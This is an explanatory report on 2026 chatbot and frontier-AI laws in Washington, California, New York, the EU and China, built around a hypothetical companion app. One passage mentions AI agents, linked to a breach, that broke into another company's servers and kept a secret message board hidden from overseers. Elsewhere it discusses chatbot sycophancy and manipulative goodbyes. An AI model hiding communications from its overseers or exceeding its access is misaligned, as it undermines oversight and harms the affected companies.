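Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires a notice at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. Their crisis protocol must cover eating disorders, which chatbots often missed in Common Sense Media's tests. Oregon passed a companion chatbot law the same month, and both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

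China's measures require a provider to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to carry out safety assessments of its service. None of the four American laws limits how much a chatbot may flatter an adult.

### What operators owe minors

In Washington the extra duties apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor or aims its chatbot at minors. Wren's records list the girl's age as nineteen, so Wren would owe her only what it owes an adult. The law doesn't require Wren to check her age, which gives operators a reason not to find out.

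The operator must give an hourly notice to users it knows are minors. It must also take reasonable measures against excessive praise, imitation romance, and pretended loneliness or guilt when a child tries to leave. The last of these measures would cover the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and his colleagues found on companion apps. Users can sue over violations, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*.

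California's governor signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. Its text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) lets an operator choose between determining each user's age and protecting every user as if they were a child. Another California law requires apps to request a user's age bracket from the phone's operating system or app store. If the girl's mother entered the right age when she set up the phone, Wren would learn that the girl was fifteen, whatever age the girl typed at sign-up.

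Wren would then have to apply default settings that only a parent can change:

- The chatbot doesn't carry memories from one conversation to the next, with an exception for information needed to keep the child safe. Users aged 16 and 17 may continue stored conversations.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- The child can spend at most two hours a day on all of the operator's chatbots together.

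If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place, whereas in ChatGPT's teen version, teenagers without a linked parent have to set their own hours. The two-hour limit covers only one company's chatbots, so the girl could still spend two hours on Wren and then two on a rival app.

The crisis rules leave operators more freedom. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or give the child a direct route to a helpline, or do both. An operator could choose the helpline every time. It must tell a parent, where practicable, once it knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, so parents in the Raines' position might not be told until after their child's death.

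Adam's Law also lists 14 things that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent. They include expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering the child out of proportion to the context. A companion that complied would offer very little of the friendship that Wren sells, so Wren might prefer to ban children. It would then have few duties under the law beyond checking ages and describing how it does so.

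Operators that continue to serve young users must assess the risks to those users before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also summarise how they tested for each covered harm and take reasonable steps to reduce the risks they find. An outside auditor must check compliance by January 2029 and every two years after that, but operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A group representing start-ups complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on them, according to an earlier analysis from the California State Assembly.

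Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If Wren negligently left push notifications on for 1,000 Californian children, it could face a penalty of $5 million. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, when most new California laws take effect. Its own rules on defaults, replies and risk assessment don't start until 1 July, so for six months Californian children may have little protection beyond the age check and the crisis protocol that covers everyone.

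New York's Article 48, which the governor signed on 28 October 2026, applies to far more products. The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) notes that the law covers most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, whether or not anyone markets them as companions. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026), the statute itself, bans 12 features for minors. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it is human or alive, imply a personal relationship, present its own opinions, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy". Customer-service bots and research tools are exempt if they can't respond on other topics.

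Wren's sign-up page would fail New York's age rules, because an operator may accept a user's stated age only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must offer at least two ways of checking age, including one that doesn't need a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the information immediately afterwards. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, complains of laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed for them. A company that deletes its records immediately may also struggle to prove that it checked.

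Only the attorney general can enforce Article 48, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The statute's text sets a start date of 1 January 2027, though The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports 1 June.

### What developers of the largest models owe

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, companies that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. New York counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. All frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic information about each model they release. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, have further duties.

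These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. In New York, the framework must cover decisions to use a model extensively inside the company as well as decisions to release it, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

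Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York treats harm as "catastrophic" only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Definitions like California's count the victims of a single incident, so the deaths of teenagers after separate conversations with a chatbot would not together count as one catastrophe, however many there were.

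New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert a public-safety authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 23 July in New York and 4 August in California if the breach counted as a critical safety incident. It may not have counted. California's SB 53 includes a loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the deception points to a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' secret message board might meet those conditions, but breaking into another company's servers without deception probably would not.

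New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic spent about $3 million on computing every hour and a half in the first half of 2026. For a company of that size, the threat of publicity and New York's power to act against large developers that don't register probably matter more than the fines. Infobae reports that Governor Kathy Hochul is considering whether to require emergency shutdown mechanisms.

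Illinois's SB 315 has similar requirements and adds independent compliance audits, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). New York will rely partly on a new research centre at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced systems and help its regulator review companies' frameworks.

EU law covers more developers. Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it and inform the firms that build on it, with some exemptions for open models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must also test such a model against attack, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since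 August 2026.

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and lending, to December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, it has postponed them to August 2028. An ordinary companion app is not on the high-risk list, so the delay matters more to the bank in Frankfurt than to Wren.

Wren could use the information that the EU makes developers share. Adam's Law requires a risk assessment of the whole chatbot, including a model that Wren did not train and cannot inspect. Under the American laws, Wren gets only what the developer publishes about its model, which may include very little about how the model responds to lonely teenagers.

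### Federal law as of December 2026

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, and two of the three speakers Keith quotes from a 1 December panel doubted it would do so within a year. The federal government has nonetheless tried to pre-empt, or override, state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), its main attempts have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute.

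The order, signed in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. Such pressure can work without a court ruling. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices, while suits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were still undecided.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

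The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would divide regulation between Washington and the states much as this report divides models from products. It covers developers of models above 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate deployers and protect minors, so Adam's Law would survive, but no other state could adopt audit requirements like Illinois's.

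Representative Lori Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than its own rules. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Where product rules reach into the model

New York's ban on flattering minors regulates product features, but flattery comes largely from training, as OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o showed. OpenAI can respond by retraining its model. Wren can stop telling its character to be affectionate, filter flattering replies or find another supplier, but none of these steps would remove the tendency from the model.

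The statute bans "design features" that produce flattering output at any point in a conversation. A court may have to decide whether a habit that a rented model learned in somebody else's training is one of Wren's design features. If it is, Wren is responsible for a fault it can't fix. Otherwise, perhaps nobody is responsible, since a developer that only rents out a model through an API doesn't clearly count as an operator. Either way, the law sets a minimum safety standard only for the operator, the arrangement that can backfire in Laufer and colleagues' game.

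The phrase "at any point" is also strict. Suppose 10,000 minors each receive 50 replies a day from a chatbot, and one reply in 1,000 is flattering. If a court counted each of those 500 flattering replies as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $12.5 million a day. A court probably wouldn't, but the statute doesn't rule it out. California's version is easier to comply with, because it requires reasonable measures against disproportionate praise. Neither law defines flattery. Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, who questions where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". It is unclear, for example, whether a maths tutoring chatbot would be allowed to praise a child's clever proof.

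Article 48 may also hinder one of the better fixes. It forbids a chatbot from using anything a minor said about their health or wellbeing in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. OpenAI's safety summaries use such statements, for example to connect a remark on Monday about being a burden with a question on Thursday about pills. California exempts information needed for a child's safety, but New York does not. An operator could argue that a separate monitor is not a feature of the companion, or that Article 47 requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. The attorney general can write rules under Article 48 that could settle the matter.

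Some of these laws also affect training data:

- China's measures require consent before a provider trains models on users' conversations.
- Adam's Law limits what an operator may do with a child's personal information from the chatbot. It may provide the service, protect users and comply with the law, but training a general model on the child's chats would be hard to justify on those grounds.
- A New York court can order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm trained on that data.

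These rules do more for privacy than for the model's behaviour. Even if people must consent before a model is trained on their intimate conversations, the model can still learn to flatter from other text or from its raters' preferences. Requiring consent could also make the model harder to improve, if the people who refuse are the ones whose crises it handles badly.

Under Adam's Law, a new version that materially changes a chatbot's performance needs a fresh risk assessment before Californian users get it. If the developer replaced the model behind Wren with little warning, Wren might be in breach before its staff noticed. Wren could protect itself by paying for a version of the model that doesn't change, if the developer offers one.

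The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, may object when developers change a model's outputs to comply with state laws. In July 2026 it voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement warning that companies that "alter or steer" outputs for this purpose risk deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A developer that trained flattery out of its model for New York would be steering its outputs, though it would be odd to call a more candid model deceptive. The warning would not apply to a one-hour session limit, which changes no replies. If the FTC adopted the statement and courts upheld it, states would find it safer to regulate time limits than what chatbots say. The privacy group EPIC argues that the agency has no power to override state law.

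### Which harms the laws reach

| Harm | Laws that reach it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| A child's dependence on a chatbot | Adam's Law, New York's Article 48, Washington's HB 2225, China's measures | Children whom an app takes for adults, and time spent on a rival app |
| Sycophancy towards adults | General consumer law and, in extreme cases, the EU's ban on harmful manipulation | Everyday flattery and bad advice |
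| Misuse of a hosted model | RAISE Act, SB 53, SB 315, EU rules on general-purpose models | Most fraud and other harm too small to be catastrophic, and smaller developers |
| Misuse of an open-weight model | The same laws, which bind the developer | What people do with their copies |
| Harm during internal use | RAISE Act and SB 53, through risk summaries and incident reports | Break-ins that injure nobody, and developers below the thresholds |

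The second row has the weakest protection. Eight states accused OpenAI in October 2026 of harming children and deceiving adults, but they sued under general consumer-protection law because they had nothing more specific. Wan Bowen, whose parents blame ChatGPT for her plan to stop her epilepsy medication, was 31, so none of the new rules for minors would have protected her. A pending New York bill, S7263A, would forbid chatbots from impersonating licensed professionals to users of any age, which could stop a companion chatbot from claiming to be a therapist. The bill explicitly excludes the firms that license the underlying technology.

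Companion companies can also fall between the two groups of laws. Suppose Wren downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it for warmth, which made models less accurate in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments. The training run would use a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so the frontier laws would not require Wren to test the altered model. If Wren banned minors, Adam's Law would not require a test either, and its lonely adult users could be talking to an untested model. If Wren allowed minors, it would have to assess the model for them, but no auditor would have to check that assessment before 2032.

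The frontier laws also cover misuse only on a catastrophic scale. A developer whose model helped thousands of people write phishing emails might have nothing to report to New York if no single incident caused $1 billion in damage.

For open-weight models, the frontier laws apply to developers, not to people who run a copy. New York's RAISE Act applies regardless of where a developer has its headquarters, so it could cover a company like Moonshot. But New York would find it hard to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no American office, and even harder to recall a released model. New York's chatbot rules exempt a business's internal use, so the RAISE Act is the relevant law for harm during that use. The quarterly summaries it requires may lead a company to consider the risks earlier, but the act doesn't require the company to isolate its test machines. The EU's duties apply mostly to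 models that reach the market and may not cover a prototype that never leaves the company.

### What companies will have to report from 2027

Large frontier developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027 through a portal that opened on 10 November. From January the public will be able to read their frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, but not most of the incident reports and internal-use summaries. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing these confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. Virginia intends to ask companies for copies of what they give New York and the EU, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). From 2027, California's emergency services office will publish an annual anonymised summary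 of the incidents reported to it.

The main new figure on the product side will be the number of crisis referrals. Washington requires operators to publish how many they issued in the previous calendar year. Starting in July 2027, California will require operators to send a similar annual report to the state's suicide-prevention office.

Outsiders can learn much less from a count of referrals than they might expect. Suppose two apps each report 10,000 referrals, all to different people in real danger. If the first had 12,000 such users and the second had 40,000, the first reached 83% of them and the second reached 25%. An app with a better detector would also report more referrals, which would make it look more dangerous. The total also doesn't show when the same person is referred repeatedly. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, which could count as more than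 100 referrals even though all of them went to one boy.

States could make the figures much more useful by also requiring companies to report how many different users they referred, how many the detector flagged and how many opened the helpline link. Companies could supply most of this from logs they already have. None of these laws requires operators to publish how often their chatbots fail in long conversations, how many minors their age checks find, or how many teenagers have a linked parent.

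Adam's Law will produce some of the missing evidence. By January 2028 and every two years after that, operators must test with children and parents whether families can find and use the safety controls. They must document the design decisions that follow, but they don't have to publish the test results.
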